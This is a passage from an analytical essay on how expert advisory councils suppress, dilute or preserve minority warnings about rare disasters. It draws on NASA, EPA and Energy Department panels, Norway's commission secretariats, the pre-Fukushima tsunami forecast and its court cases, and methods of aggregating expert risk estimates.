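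Their article appeared two days after the shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Some former members told the newspaper that NASA had been trying to suppress their criticism. One of them, Seymour Himmel, said they had been "telling it like it was". John Stewart, a consultant who had argued for years that staff cuts were becoming dangerous, said the removals interrupted the panel's work and left much of his research unused.

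NASA said the panel needed younger members with skills in new technologies. The departing members and consultants had served for an average of 12 years. A spokeswoman said, "It had nothing to do with shooting the messenger."

The timing gives NASA some support. The panel's own account dates the removals to the spring of 2001, although Broad and Hulse's opening paragraph suggests that they followed a warning "last year", meaning the panel's report of March 2002. NASA therefore cannot have removed the members in retaliation for that report, though it could have been reacting to their earlier criticism. The panel also had its own succession plan, under which five of its existing consultants became members, and its chair, Richard Blomberg, stayed until his term ended in March 2002. But NASA could have refreshed the panel by replacing one or two people a year. Another former member, Norris Krone,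 pointed out that removing most of the members together in mid-term was unusual.

The removals did not quiet the panel, if that was NASA's aim. In its March 2002 report, the panel said that its safety concerns were greater than ever before, and that NASA had put off safety improvements and used money meant for long-term safety to keep the shuttles flying. Blomberg told Congress that this was the strongest safety concern the panel had raised in his 15 years with it (*Statement of Richard Blomberg*). But the removals did take experience from the panel and delay its work, and the new members were only settling in as the year ended.

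The loss of Columbia is weak evidence for the panel's warning that NASA's margin for error was shrinking. It was one accident, and its immediate cause was a piece of insulating foam that damaged the shuttle's wing at launch, while the delayed upgrades that the panel listed concerned engine monitoring, cockpit electronics, wiring and a radiator valve. The report also said that safety had "not yet been compromised", and Blomberg told Congress he was not worried about the next flight.

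The accident investigators criticised the panel for having too little influence. FlightGlobal reported that all nine members and both consultants resigned in September 2003. NASA appointed a new panel with a new charter that November. Replacing the members in 2001 had not given the panel more influence, and by 2003 its critics wanted to change its powers as well as its membership.

### The EPA's particulate matter panel

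The EPA must review its limits on common air pollutants every five years. A standing council of seven members, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, advises on the reviews. By law, it must include a physician, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and someone from a state air pollution agency. Seven people cannot cover all the relevant science, so a larger panel of specialists on particulate matter (fine, inhalable dust and soot) helped the committee.

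In October 2018 Andrew Wheeler, Pruitt's successor, disbanded the specialist panel and replaced five of the committee's seven members. Four of the five new members came from environmental agencies in Republican-controlled states, and two of the five had already questioned evidence that lower pollution limits would improve health. Shortly after these changes, according to Feinstein and Hemel, EPA staff released an assessment that long-term exposure to particulate matter was likely to cause cancer. The EPA wanted to finish its review by December 2020, and a smaller group of advisers might have made that easier.

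The new committee, whose members Wheeler had appointed, criticised the staff's assessment as not comprehensive or systematic enough. This was useful to an administration that wanted less regulation. But in April 2019 the committee also told Wheeler that it lacked the expertise to do the job alone, and asked him to bring back the specialist panel or appoint one with similar expertise. He refused and offered consultants on an "as needed" basis. He also refused to give the committee more time.

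One of the two members Wheeler kept was Mark Frampton, a lung specialist who filled the physician's seat. Frampton publicly defended the staff's assessment and criticised the way Cox was running the committee. The legal requirement for a physician may have protected a dissenter, though Wheeler could have appointed another doctor. Frampton's case also shows how new appointments can put a view in the minority. He disagreed with most of the committee, but he was defending a conclusion reached by the EPA's own scientists.

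In October 2019 former members of the specialist panel reconvened on their own. They advised the EPA that its limits on fine particles did not protect public health, but the agency kept those limits in December 2020. Other dismissed advisers have since done the same. After the Commerce Department closed the Census Scientific Advisory Committee in March 2025, its members set up an independent version and published their recommendations, according to Scientific American. Scientists have also formed unofficial rivals to the government's vaccine and autism committees. Reconvening keeps a warning in public view and preserves the group's expertise, but it does not restore members' official access. An agency can also ignore the new group more easily than a committee it is legally required to consult.

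### The Energy Department's climate group

In the spring of 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, personally recruited five well-known critics of mainstream views on climate science to write a report on the subject. John Christy and Roy Spencer work on satellite temperature records, Judith Curry is a climate scientist, Steven Koonin is a physicist and former chief scientist at BP, and Ross McKitrick is an economist. According to Parenteau and Orford, the group worked in secret and finished in May. The Energy Department published the draft report on 29 July, and the EPA cited it the same day in a proposal to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health.

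This was the reverse of a minority warning, because the five thought the danger was smaller than most experts believed. The government had given every seat to people who held a view few experts shared. The department said that the group would provide "clarity and balance". There is a reasonable case for asking critics to test a consensus, since specialists can share the same mistakes. Koonin had proposed an earlier version of the idea in 2017, in which a "red team" of critics would attack a scientific assessment while a "blue team" defended it, but Wright's group had no blue team.

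The authors had agreed to write the report only if no official edited it. This condition protected them from political pressure but also let them disregard experts inside the department. According to Scientific American, e-mails the government released during the legal proceedings show that internal reviewers had called some of the report's claims "misleading" and "factually incorrect" before publication. More than 85 scientists later published a rebuttal.

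Two campaign groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued, arguing that the department's group was an advisory committee and that the department had ignored the rules on balance and openness. In September 2025 the judge ruled that the Federal Advisory Committee Act applied but refused a preliminary injunction because the plaintiffs had not shown irreparable harm, according to Mealey's *Mass. Federal Judge Rules ‘Secret’ Climate Change Resistance Group Subject To FACA* (2025). By then the department had dissolved the group, and it argued that this left nothing to decide.

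The court disagreed, declaring on 30 January 2026 that the group had been subject to the Act and that the violations were "established as a matter of law", as quoted in the Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law*. But according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, the court was satisfied that the government had repaired the harm by releasing the group's records, and it dismissed the EPA from the case because it found no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the Energy Department had broken the Act.

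The plaintiffs therefore won a declaration and a set of documents. Parenteau and Orford had hoped for more, and had argued that a court could bar agencies from using the report at all. By the time of the judgment, the report had been public for six months and the EPA had already used it in its proposal. If this is the usual penalty, a minister in a hurry may decide that breaking the balance rule is worth it.

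A court did act in time to affect the membership of another committee. In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked the appointment of the people Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had chosen to replace the 17 vaccine advisers he dismissed in June 2025, ruling that the selection probably violated the balance requirement. According to Scientific American, the health department then rewrote the committee's charter to broaden its scope and focus on vaccine risks. Even when a court enforces the balance rule, a department may still be able to change the members' job.

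### Closures and dismissals in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration closed committees on a scale unprecedented in the public records, which go back to 1997. On 19 February 2025 the president ordered officials to list advisory committees they considered unnecessary. By July 2026 the administration had terminated or suspended more than 100 committees, according to NPR's *Trump cuts target federal advisory boards* (2026). Riddle (2026) reported in *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* that hundreds of experts lost their positions. By the Union of Concerned Scientists' count, the administration closed 27% of active science committees in its first six months.

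Scientific American gives figures for four agencies that fund or carry out research.

| Agency | Committees closed in 2025 | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 77 | More than a quarter of its total, compared with two closures in fiscal year 2024 |
| National Science Foundation | 14 | Out of 52 |
| NASA | 6 | Out of 11 |
| Energy | 6 | Replaced by one general committee |

Not all of these committees were in a position to give warnings. Public Citizen's *Trump 2.0’s Health Policy Playbook* counts 75 closures at the health department out of 273 committees and lists them by name. More than 20 were "special emphasis panels" at the National Institutes of Health, temporary groups whose members serve for a single meeting. The total therefore overstates how much standing advice the department lost. At the National Science Foundation, by contrast, all but one of the panels that review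 grant applications survived, and the other closures were of committees that advised on whole fields such as engineering and cybersecurity.

The surviving committees also met less. The FDA's advisory committees met on 15 days in 2025, down from 41 in 2024, according to Public Citizen. An agency can also let seats fall empty. Members' terms on the EPA's children's health committee expired in February 2026, six months after the agency asked for nominations, which the Union of Concerned Scientists counts as a disruption.

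Long fixed terms did not protect advisers either. In April 2026 the administration dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board, which both advises and oversees the National Science Foundation. They held staggered six-year terms, according to Truthout's *Trump's Attack on Science Escalates With Firing of Entire National Science Board*. Staggered terms are meant to prevent one president from replacing a whole board at once, but they only work if the president cannot dismiss members early. The dismissal e-mails included no reason, Eos' *Trump Terminates Entire National Science Board* reported. A White House spokesperson later said that a 2021 Supreme Court decision had raised constitutional questions about the board because the Senate does not confirm its members.

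The administration generally says that the committees wasted money and achieved little. The February order's stated aims were to reduce waste, lower inflation and promote freedom and innovation. A health department spokesperson said that the old committees had "allowed the United States to remain the sickest developed nation" despite enormous spending. NASA's head of science, Nicola Fox, told Nature that the agency still gets advice from scientists in other ways, including through the National Academies.

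Some critics of the closures accept part of this argument. Carrie Wolinetz, who used to run advisory panels at the National Institutes of Health, said that some committees do outlive their purpose and that regular reviews make sense. But a review would normally assess what each committee had contributed, and the administration has not explained most of the closures individually. People will ask why a minister dismissed a single critic, but when a minister closes 77 committees together, it is much harder to tell whether any were closed in retaliation for what their members had said.

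Merging committees can silence specialists even if nobody intends it. The Energy Department replaced six committees, on fields such as high-energy physics and scientific computing, with one committee for all its science. Juan Meza, a mathematician who served on one of the six, doubts that members with only a passing knowledge of some fields can give good advice about them. The new committee's chair, the physicist Persis Drell, says it is listening to researchers' concerns.

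A simple calculation suggests that Meza has a point. Suppose that six fields each had their own 12-member committee, and that a single 12-member committee with two seats per field replaces them all. If 10% of the experts in one field think a technology is dangerous, and members are drawn at random from each field, the chance that none of those experts gets a seat rises from 28% on the old committee to 81% on the new one.

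## Who sets the question and drafts the report

An expert may join a council and still not see the danger she worries about on the agenda. Most members have other jobs and meet for a few hours at a time. The secretariat works between meetings, and its routine decisions can weaken a warning without anyone arguing against it.

### What a secretariat can do to a warning

A council asked to list the disasters that have happened at a site will produce a shorter list than one asked to list those that could happen. In Norway, civil servants write the first draft of a commission's mandate before ministers see it. One of them told Hesstvedt and Christensen that the finance ministry's thinking was "the questions you ask determine the answers you get". If the question leaves out a danger, a member who wants to warn about it first has to get the question changed.

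Staff also choose which papers members read and which witnesses they hear. They may simply invite people they know, but if three engineers explain a safeguard and nobody explains how it could fail, the council has little reason to doubt the safeguard. A member can bring another paper to the meeting, but colleagues will not have read it.

Short review periods favour members who agree with the draft. If 200 pages arrive two days before a meeting, agreeing takes no work, while an objector has to find the error, gather evidence and write a replacement. Staff can also postpone a disputed item to a later report. This is especially damaging to a warning about a rare disaster, because the disaster usually doesn't happen in the meantime, so the delay looks harmless.

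Minutes determine what people outside the room can learn about a disagreement. An entry such as "A member raised the issue of uncertainty" could describe a request for a footnote or a claim that the danger is a hundred times greater than everyone else thinks. If the minutes give no names or numbers, a minister can't tell how many members objected or how strongly.

Whoever writes the first draft decides whether it includes a warning, and members who disagree have to persuade their colleagues to change it. The secretariat then collects comments and decides which to accept. It could accept 95 out of 100 and still leave out the five that would have changed the conclusion, and only the people who sent those five would know.

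Publishing the comments makes this harder to hide. Japan's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion has released an e-mail log, *メーリングリスト［choshu2］における議論*, from its work on the Nankai Trough, a major undersea fault zone. According to the log, ministry staff sent members a draft for comment on 1 May, one member replied the same day, and staff shared revised material on 7 May.

There is a good case for using ministry staff despite these risks. They work on the subject full time and know the law, the budget and what the government has already tried. They can draft quickly and warn members when a recommendation would be impossible to carry out. Most of the academics whom Hesstvedt and Christensen interviewed valued the officials' knowledge, including some who complained about their interference. An official who helped to write a warning can also explain it to a minister after the council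 has finished its work. Independent staff would have the same influence over the report and might have strong views of their own, so members need to be able to see and reverse what the staff do, whoever employs them.

### Who writes for Norway's commissions

Hesstvedt and Christensen's study is the best evidence on how often ministries can use these levers. They interviewed 11 academics and 15 civil servants, most of whom had worked on at least two commissions. They sorted the answers by who exercised control (politicians or officials) and when (in setting up the commission or during its work). They then looked for the same patterns in their data on the commissions, which had 4,066 members and 1,452 secretaries in all.

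| Affiliation | Chairs | Members | Secretaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 48% | 26% | 6% |
| Ministry civil servants | 4% | 10% | 63% |

Academics often led the commissions, but ministry officials usually drafted the reports. The average commission had 3.5 secretaries, 1.72 of them from the ministry that had appointed it. The finance ministry, the most powerful in Norway, supplied significantly more of its own staff as secretaries than other ministries did, even after the researchers allowed for the size of the secretariat. It also appointed a larger number of senior officials as members. The culture ministry, one of the weakest, supplied the fewest of both, although only one of these differences was statistically significant.

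The interviews give some idea of how officials used these positions. An academic who chaired a commission for the finance ministry told the secretaries to follow the chair's instructions rather than the ministry's, and reported that they "got furious". A civil servant said the finance ministry normally has a representative on each commission, whom the secretariat alerts if it thinks things are going wrong. A member who raises an awkward point in such a commission may face a prepared reply at the next meeting.

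The researchers also looked for political selection by counting academics who had served on several commissions but only under left-leaning governments or only under centre-right ones. Commissions had an average of 2.55 academics, of whom 0.57 fit this description. This probably overstates favouritism, because half of the academics with two appointments would fit by chance if each appointment were equally likely to come from either side. The finance ministry's commissions had significantly more of these academics than others did, which is stronger evidence of favouritism because chance should affect all ministries.

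These figures measure officials' opportunity to change a commission's conclusions, not whether they did so. A ministry secretary could just as well protect a dissenter's paragraph as delete it. Determining whether a secretariat changed how a warning was handled requires the drafts, the minutes and a record of what happened next. Inquiries and lawsuits after the Fukushima disaster made much of that material public.

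### The 2002 forecast for the Japan Trench

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake off north-eastern Japan sent a tsunami that flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The water knocked out the emergency power, three reactors overheated, and the plant released a large amount of radioactive material. Four expert bodies had already considered the danger.

| Body | Parent organisation | Task |
|---|---|---|
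| Earthquake Research Committee | Education and science ministry | Estimate the chance of future earthquakes |
| Expert committee on trench earthquakes | Central Disaster Management Council, with Cabinet Office staff | Choose which earthquakes disaster plans should cover |
| Tsunami Evaluation Subcommittee | Japan Society of Civil Engineers, a professional body | Standardise tsunami calculations for nuclear plants |
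| Seismic safety working group | Economy ministry, which included the nuclear regulator | Review plant operators' safety reports |

In 1997, seven government agencies wrote a guide to tsunami planning that assumed a large tsunami could start anywhere along the Japan Trench, where the Pacific plate slides under Japan. According to a 2015 conference abstract by the journalist Takashi Soeda, this implied a wave of about 8.6 metres at Fukushima Daiichi. The plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), was assuming 3.5 metres. The power industry's federation asked officials not to publish figures for the largest tsunamis, arguing that they would cause social confusion.

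The Earthquake Research Committee published its own forecast of "tsunami earthquakes", which shake the land only weakly but raise unusually large waves, on 31 July 2002. The seismologist Kunihiko Shimazaki, who chaired the subcommittee on long-term forecasts, explains the reasoning in *予測されたにもかかわらず，被害想定から外された巨大津波* (2011), an article about a giant tsunami that experts forecast but planners left out of their damage estimates. Three such earthquakes had struck in 400 years, in 1611, 1677 and 1896. The committee placed two in the north of the trench and one in the south. It saw no important difference between the seabed in the two areas, so it concluded that another could strike anywhere along the trench, including off Fukushima.

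Three earthquakes in 400 years is an average of 0.0075 a year. If they occur independently at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next 30 years is 1 − e<sup>−0.225</sup>, or about 20%, the figure the committee published. Each earthquake would break about 200 of the trench's 800 kilometres, so there are four possible locations. The chance for any one of them, such as the stretch off Fukushima, was therefore about 5.5% over 30 years, or 1 in 533 each year.

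Just before publication, a paragraph appeared on the report's cover page, warning readers that data on past earthquakes were limited and that they should take care when using the results for disaster planning. The committee had not discussed it. When an official telephoned Shimazaki, who had led the work, for his consent, he objected to the last-minute addition but not to its content. The call ended without agreement, but the staff kept the paragraph in the published report.

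Pressure from the Cabinet Office became public a few weeks later, when it emerged at an open meeting on 26 August that the minister for disaster management had raised the forecast with the education and science minister. A Cabinet Office representative asked the earthquake researchers to show how far planners could rely on each result. The committee responded by grading its forecasts from A to D for reliability. In March 2003 it gave the trench forecast an A for the size of the earthquake but a C for both its location and probability.

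Planners had good reason to want to know how strong the evidence was, but a C for probability can easily be mistaken for a low probability. The C meant that the estimate rested on few earthquakes, so the true chance could have been higher or lower than 20%.

The nuclear regulator asked TEPCO about the forecast in August 2002. TEPCO replied that historical records showed no tsunami earthquake off Fukushima, and the regulator told it to find out why the committee thought one possible. TEPCO consulted only one member of the committee's trench subcommittee, who had opposed the conclusion. It told the regulator about this objection and promised to deal with the matter through probability calculations, which the regulator accepted. The dissenting opinion in the Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgments of the Supreme Court* (2022) describes the exchange. The regulator had let the company choose which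 expert to consult and did not properly examine the forecast itself.

### The disaster council leaves Fukushima out

The forecast was one council's official view, but it became a minority view when another council took up the subject. The disaster council's expert committee, which had to decide which earthquakes national plans should cover, held its second meeting on 19 February 2004. Shimazaki was one of 11 members present, and they had two hours.

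The committee's minutes, *議事録（第２回）* (2004), begin with a long presentation by the secretariat. The secretariat had assembled maps of past shaking, tsunami records, satellite measurements of the moving plates and recent research, which a group of part-time advisers could hardly have done alone. It then proposed that plans cover earthquakes that had already happened at a particular place, even if only once. Plans would leave out possible earthquakes with no recorded precedent at that place until further research justified adding them. The stretch near the trench off Fukushima and Ibaraki had no such precedent, so the rule excluded it.

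The secretariat openly told members that science could not rule out the earthquakes it wanted to omit, and it mentioned the Jogan earthquake of 869, whose tsunami killed about 1,000 people near present-day Sendai.

At least three members questioned the rule. One pointed out that the next earthquake was less likely in an area that had just released its strain than in neighbouring areas. Another, whose name is replaced with black dots in the minutes, warned that the committee was excluding rare giant disasters altogether and had to accept the consequences. An official replied that the government needed a consistent cutoff.

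Shimazaki said the strongest objection to his view was practical. Others at the meeting thought it impossible to tell towns in Fukushima and Ibaraki to build defences against a giant tsunami when those towns had never experienced one. He answered that planning only for past earthquakes would leave the government always a step behind.

The secretariat's press summary, *議事概要について* (2004), lists several of these doubts without naming anyone. It then says there was no major objection to the secretariat's basic approach, and asks staff to sort out the list of earthquakes before the next meeting. Shimazaki attributes that conclusion to the committee's chair. The full minutes came out only on 14 September 2011, six months after the disaster. Until then, readers of the summary could see that someone had worried about giant tsunamis in places with no history of them, but not that several members had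 challenged the rule.

The secretariat's proposal decided a great deal, because objectors had to overturn a finished scheme in one meeting. But it is not clear that the members merely ratified it. They could see what the rule excluded and discussed it, and some appear to have agreed with the rule for their own reasons. If Shimazaki had persuaded most of his colleagues, the chair would have found it hard to sum up as he did.

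The committee's final report in January 2006 left out the earthquakes off Fukushima. National damage estimates covered only tsunamis from further north. Shimazaki points out that coastal walls north of the Oshika Peninsula were designed for tsunamis, while those to the south were designed for storm surges. He calculates that 78% of the people who died in 2011 were on coasts from Rikuzentakata southwards where the water rose to more than twice the planned height. A warning could have helped people decide where to build and when to evacuate, though better plans would not have saved everyone who died there.

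### TEPCO's calculation and Okamura's question

In September 2006 Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission issued new guidance that plants should withstand even extremely rare tsunamis, and the regulator told operators to recheck their reactors. TEPCO commissioned a calculation based on the 2002 forecast. The result, received around April 2008, was a wave reaching 15.707 metres above sea level at the south-eastern edge of a site that stood at 10 metres. The plant's original design had assumed 3.122 metres. TEPCO's managers knew of the result by June.

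The company considered countermeasures, then decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the forecast further. The society's tsunami subcommittee included researchers from TEPCO and other power companies, and its 2002 method placed no tsunami source near the trench off Fukushima. When the subcommittee met in March 2004, members were to send TEPCO their corrections to the previous meeting's draft minutes, according to the subcommittee's minutes.

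The civil engineers had a way to record disagreement without settling it. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers' *ロジックツリーの重みのアンケート結果(平成20年度)* (2014) describes a 2008 questionnaire that asked 39 experts to divide weight between rival assumptions, and 34 replied. The organisers multiplied seismologists' answers by four, so five seismologists who favoured one assumption would count as much as 20 engineers who favoured the opposite, and the model would give each assumption a weight of 0.5. Such a model includes minority views in proportion to their support. But somebody still has to decide how much weight to give each profession, and including a view in the model does not oblige anyone to act on it, for example by building a wall.

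Yukinobu Okamura, a geologist who headed an earthquake research centre at a national institute, raised the danger again in June 2009. He sat on the working group reviewing TEPCO's interim safety report on Fukushima Daiichi. Geologists had by then traced sand that the Jogan tsunami had carried far inland, and Okamura asked why the report did not discuss the earthquake behind it. A TEPCO representative answered that the earthquake had not caused much damage. Okamura disagreed, but the interim report was about shaking, and the regulator's officials deferred the discussion of tsunamis to the final report. *上申書* (2015), a petition to prosecutors from lawyers seeking criminal charges, cites investigators' record of an interview with him.

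Okamura's warning failed because the agenda let officials put it off without showing that he was wrong. They could truthfully say they would consider it later, but TEPCO had still not delivered the final report when the tsunami struck, four and a half years after the regulator asked for the review. TEPCO also did not tell the regulator about its 15.7-metre estimate until just before the accident, so the working group discussed the Jogan tsunami without knowing that TEPCO had already calculated a wave well above the level of the site.

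On 3 March 2011, eight days before the disaster, the earthquake headquarters' secretariat met power companies to discuss the Japan Trench forecast. Hashimoto, Shimazaki and Sagiya (2015) examine how the meeting came about and what was wrong with it in a volume from the Seismological Society of Japan.

### Uncertain science and hindsight

The forecast was open to serious scientific doubt. A week after it came out, the seismologist Masakazu Otake wrote to the committee that the 1611 earthquake might have been of a different type. If so, the committee would have only two examples of tsunami earthquakes. Some researchers thought that differences in the seabed made such earthquakes less likely in the south. Reliable records went back only to the seventeenth century. But the subcommittee had considered the main objections before reaching its conclusion. According to a trial report by the victims'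 lawyer Yuichi Kaido (2018), the tsunami historian Yoshinobu Tsuji testified in 2018 that the forecast was a consensus specialists had reached through discussion.

The forecast also underestimated the size of the earthquake. It gave a tsunami magnitude (a measure of an earthquake's size based on its waves) of about 8.2, but the actual figure was 9.1, which means more than 20 times the energy. Few seismologists had expected an earthquake that large, and the Seismological Society's *地震学の今を問う* (2012) includes an article on what they would have needed to foresee it.

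In a 2012 lecture, *３．１１地震から１年*, Shimazaki compared the 15.7 metres in TEPCO's calculation with the 15.5 metres that the water reached. The match is partly a coincidence, because the calculation had water entering from the south-east and standing about 2.6 metres deep near the reactor buildings. In 2011 the water also entered from the east, and it reached a depth of about 5.5 metres.

These differences decided the Supreme Court's ruling of 17 June 2022 on evacuees' claims for compensation from the state. Three of the four judges asked whether the accident would still have happened if the economy minister had ordered TEPCO to act on the forecast. They reasoned that TEPCO would probably have built a seawall to stop the calculated tsunami, since that was the normal precaution at the time. That wall would have protected mainly the south-eastern side, so the real tsunami would probably have flooded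 the plant anyway. They therefore held that the state was not liable.

The majority did not decide whether the forecast was reliable enough to require action. The lawyer Shinsuke Toyonaga told Stars and Stripes (2022) that the court should have decided this. One judge in the majority, Hiroyuki Kanno, wrote separately that both TEPCO and the state had been far too slow to check the forecast.

Another, Koichi Kusano, considered what would have happened if the earthquake had been the size the committee predicted. He examined each reactor and concluded that the plant would probably have escaped a similar accident, because some outside power would have survived or returned quickly. But he was troubled by how much of this depended on luck. For example, Unit 4's fuel happened to be in a storage pool, and Unit 3 happened to be drawing power through Unit 2.

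Mamoru Miura, the dissenting judge, thought the minister should have issued an order by about July 2003. A seawall takes years to build, so TEPCO would also have needed a quicker way to protect the emergency generators, such as watertight doors, which would probably have prevented the disaster even though the water was deeper than forecast. Miura thought the C grades reflected a lack of data and did not make the forecast unreasonable. He also gave little weight to the disaster council's exclusion. He saw it as partly a policy decision about which places should have to draw up plans, so it did not show that the forecast was scientifically unsound.

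Other courts have disagreed about the forecast. In 2017 the Fukushima District Court found that the state and TEPCO could have foreseen the danger from the forecast, according to The Japan Times' *Government, Tepco ordered to pay ¥500 million in damages for Fukushima disaster* (2017). A Tokyo court acquitted three former TEPCO executives of criminal charges in 2019, ruling that they could not have foreseen such a tsunami, according to the Daily Herald (2022). In a separate lawsuit in July 2022, the Tokyo District Court said the forecast had "a considerable scientific reliability", as quoted in The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022). It ordered former executives to pay 13 trillion yen. The Tokyo High Court later overturned that order and held that the tsunami had not been foreseeable, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima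 disaster compensation ruling*.

The forecast warranted attention despite its uncertainty. Miura cites international guidance that an existing reactor should suffer severe core damage no more than once in 10,000 years of operation. The forecast implied a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima about once in 533 years. If a sceptic gave the committee's theory a one-in-ten chance of being right, and thought the earthquake impossible otherwise, the annual chance of the earthquake would still be about 1 in 5,300. If every such tsunami damaged a reactor core, the risk of core damage would be nearly twice the limit. If the plant had an even chance of avoiding core damage, the risk would fall just below the limit.

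The case for waiting therefore depended heavily on how well the plant would withstand a flood. Kusano's reassuring answer relied on where the fuel and power connections were on the day of the accident, which nobody could have known in 2004 or 2008. A council given the right question could have requested a study of the plant's chances in a flood. None of the four bodies did this in time, because the disaster council was choosing earthquakes for national plans, the civil engineers were studying how to calculate waves, and the regulator's working group was reviewing a report on shaking.

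Shimazaki has a stake in this account because others set his own forecast aside. His emphasis has also changed. In 2011 he blamed the government's decision to adopt the civil engineers' approach, but in *How was the long-term forecast of tsunami earthquake distorted?* (2021) he accuses TEPCO and "related forces" of distorting the science. Still, the 2004 minutes support his account of how the disaster council set the forecast aside. The government has since abandoned the rule that the secretariat proposed at that meeting. Following an expert committee's report in September 2011, it now plans for the largest class of earthquake and tsunami, according to a Cabinet Office white paper.

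## How members settle a disagreement

A council can end a disagreement with a summary, like the one that closed the Japanese disaster committee's debate in 2004. It can also negotiate a text that everyone accepts, take a vote, or publish its members' different estimates side by side. Each procedure treats an estimate far from the others differently, even if nobody changes their mind about the risk.

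### Consensus, votes and ranges

In consensus drafting, members revise a text until nobody objects strongly enough to block it. This tends to cut off extreme estimates. Suppose nine of a council's ten members think the chance of an accident is between 0.05% and 0.2%, and the tenth thinks it is between 0.05% and 10%. Only the tenth accepts that the chance might be higher than 0.2%, so a report that includes only what everyone accepts would give 0.2% as the upper limit.

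A lone dissenter has some bargaining power because she can refuse to sign the report. But she may get only a mildly worded sentence, such as "a serious accident cannot be excluded", which her colleagues can accept without moving their own estimates towards hers.

A vote ends the argument without anyone having to pretend to agree, and it shows how many members lost. But the result depends on which question members vote on. If one member puts the risk at 10% and nine put it at 0.1%, a proposition that the risk exceeds 1% fails nine to one, while a proposition that it exceeds 0.05% passes unanimously. Neither result shows that one member's estimate is a hundred times higher than the others'.

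Reporting a range preserves the outlying estimate, but a range alone can mislead. A minister who reads "between 0.1% and 10%" may assume that the experts are spread evenly across it and take about 5% as the estimate, though no expert holds that view. The council can prevent this by saying how many members support each figure and why.

### Combining ten estimates

Suppose ten experts estimate the chance that a technology will cause a disaster. Nine say 0.1% and one says 10%. A ministry that wants a single figure can combine these estimates in several ways.

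The median, the midpoint when the estimates are in order, is 0.1%. The arithmetic mean, the total divided by ten, is (9 × 0.1% + 10%) ÷ 10 = 1.09%. The geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of all ten estimates, is (0.001<sup>9</sup> × 0.1)<sup>1/10</sup> = 10<sup>−2.8</sup>, or about 0.16%.

The three measures respond very differently if the tenth expert gives another answer.

| Tenth expert's estimate | Median | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
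|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.16% | 1.09% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.19% | 5.09% |

No single member of this group can move the median, so it is defensible when the outlier is probably a mistake, such as a misplaced decimal point, or when members might exaggerate to sway the result. The drawback is that a lone expert who is right can't move it either. The median would stay at 0.1% if four of the ten experts said 10%, and would jump to 5.05% if a fifth joined them.

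The geometric mean is suitable when experts use the same kind of evidence and their errors are multiplicative, so that an estimate ten times too high is as likely as one ten times too low. This is plausible when each expert has multiplied the chances of several separate failures. But if errors that large were common, nine identical answers would be surprising. The geometric mean is also very sensitive to low estimates, and a single estimate of zero would make the combined figure zero.

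The arithmetic mean makes sense when the experts rely on rival theories and the ministry thinks each expert is equally likely to have the right one. There is then a 90% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 10%, which gives 1.09% overall. About 92% of that figure comes from the one expert who estimated 10%, so it depends heavily on whether she deserves a tenth of the weight. If the ministry gave her theory only a 1% chance of being right, the combined risk would be about 0.2%, which is still twice the median. If it learned that the other nine had all used the same computer model, it might count them as one opinion and weight the two theories equally, which would give 5.05%.

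Disagreements about catastrophic risk are often about theory, as the dispute over the Japan Trench was. That favours the arithmetic mean, provided that the lone expert's theory has survived criticism from the other nine. If a precaution is worth its cost whenever the risk exceeds 1%, only the arithmetic mean justifies it, so an official who picks the median for the summary in effect rejects it.

### Why experts hide their disagreements

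A council can't report a range if its members won't admit that they disagree. *On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2007) traces this reluctance to members' concern for their reputations. Its model begins with a committee of two experts who must approve or reject a project on the public's behalf.

A two-member committee decides whether to approve a project. The project's expected value is slightly negative, so the committee should reject it unless it learns something new. Each member receives a private signal that the project is good or bad. A competent member's signal is always right, while an incompetent member's is no better than a coin toss. Members don't know whether they are competent. They tell each other their signals and then vote, and the project passes only if both vote for it. They care about the project's value and whether outsiders think they are competent. Outsiders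 judge them without knowing how the project turned out.

Two competent members always receive the same signal, so if the members disagree, at least one of them must be incompetent. Suppose outsiders start by giving each member a 50% chance of being competent. Both are competent a quarter of the time, and then they always agree. Otherwise they agree half the time, by luck. An outsider should therefore raise the chance that each is competent to 60% after seeing them agree, or lower it to 33% after seeing them disagree.

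The drop to 33% applies to both members, because outsiders can't tell which of them was right. Both therefore gain by claiming afterwards that they had agreed all along. If the committee approves the project, each says that the signs were good, and if it rejects the project, that they were bad. An outsider who understands the incentive learns nothing from this united front, because the members would have said the same if they had disagreed in private.

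Reputation can also distort the decision. If the members act only on the evidence, they approve the project when both signals are good and reject it otherwise. An approval therefore shows that they agreed, but a rejection may mean that they were split. With the same starting figures, outsiders give each member a 60% chance of being competent after an approval and about 45% after a rejection. Members who care enough about their reputations will therefore sometimes approve a project on mixed evidence. The model predicts that committees are drawn to whichever choice seemed less likely at the start, whether or not it is the more cautious one, because that choice suggests stronger agreement.

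Visser and Swank cite the committee that sets US interest rates as evidence that committees present a united front. Only 8% of its votes on policy directives between 1966 and 1996 were dissents, and they quote a former vice-chairman as saying, "We should argue in the Board meetings but close ranks in public." The low dissent rate could also mean that members persuaded each other, which is one explanation for why Norwegian academics rarely dissent.

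When applied to rare disasters, the model's least realistic assumption is that competent experts always agree. Two excellent seismologists can disagree about a fault for their whole careers. But members still have a reason to hide a legitimate disagreement if ministers and journalists believe it shows that the experts don't know their subject.

Visser and Swank also describe people who would rather dissent openly. An academic adviser may want a reputation for independent thinking, and a member who represents an organisation may need to show that he voted as it wished. Forcing a committee to publish its debates may move the argument into private meetings beforehand, as *How Committees of Experts Interact with the Outside World* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2008) predicts.

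### Consensus in environmental assessments

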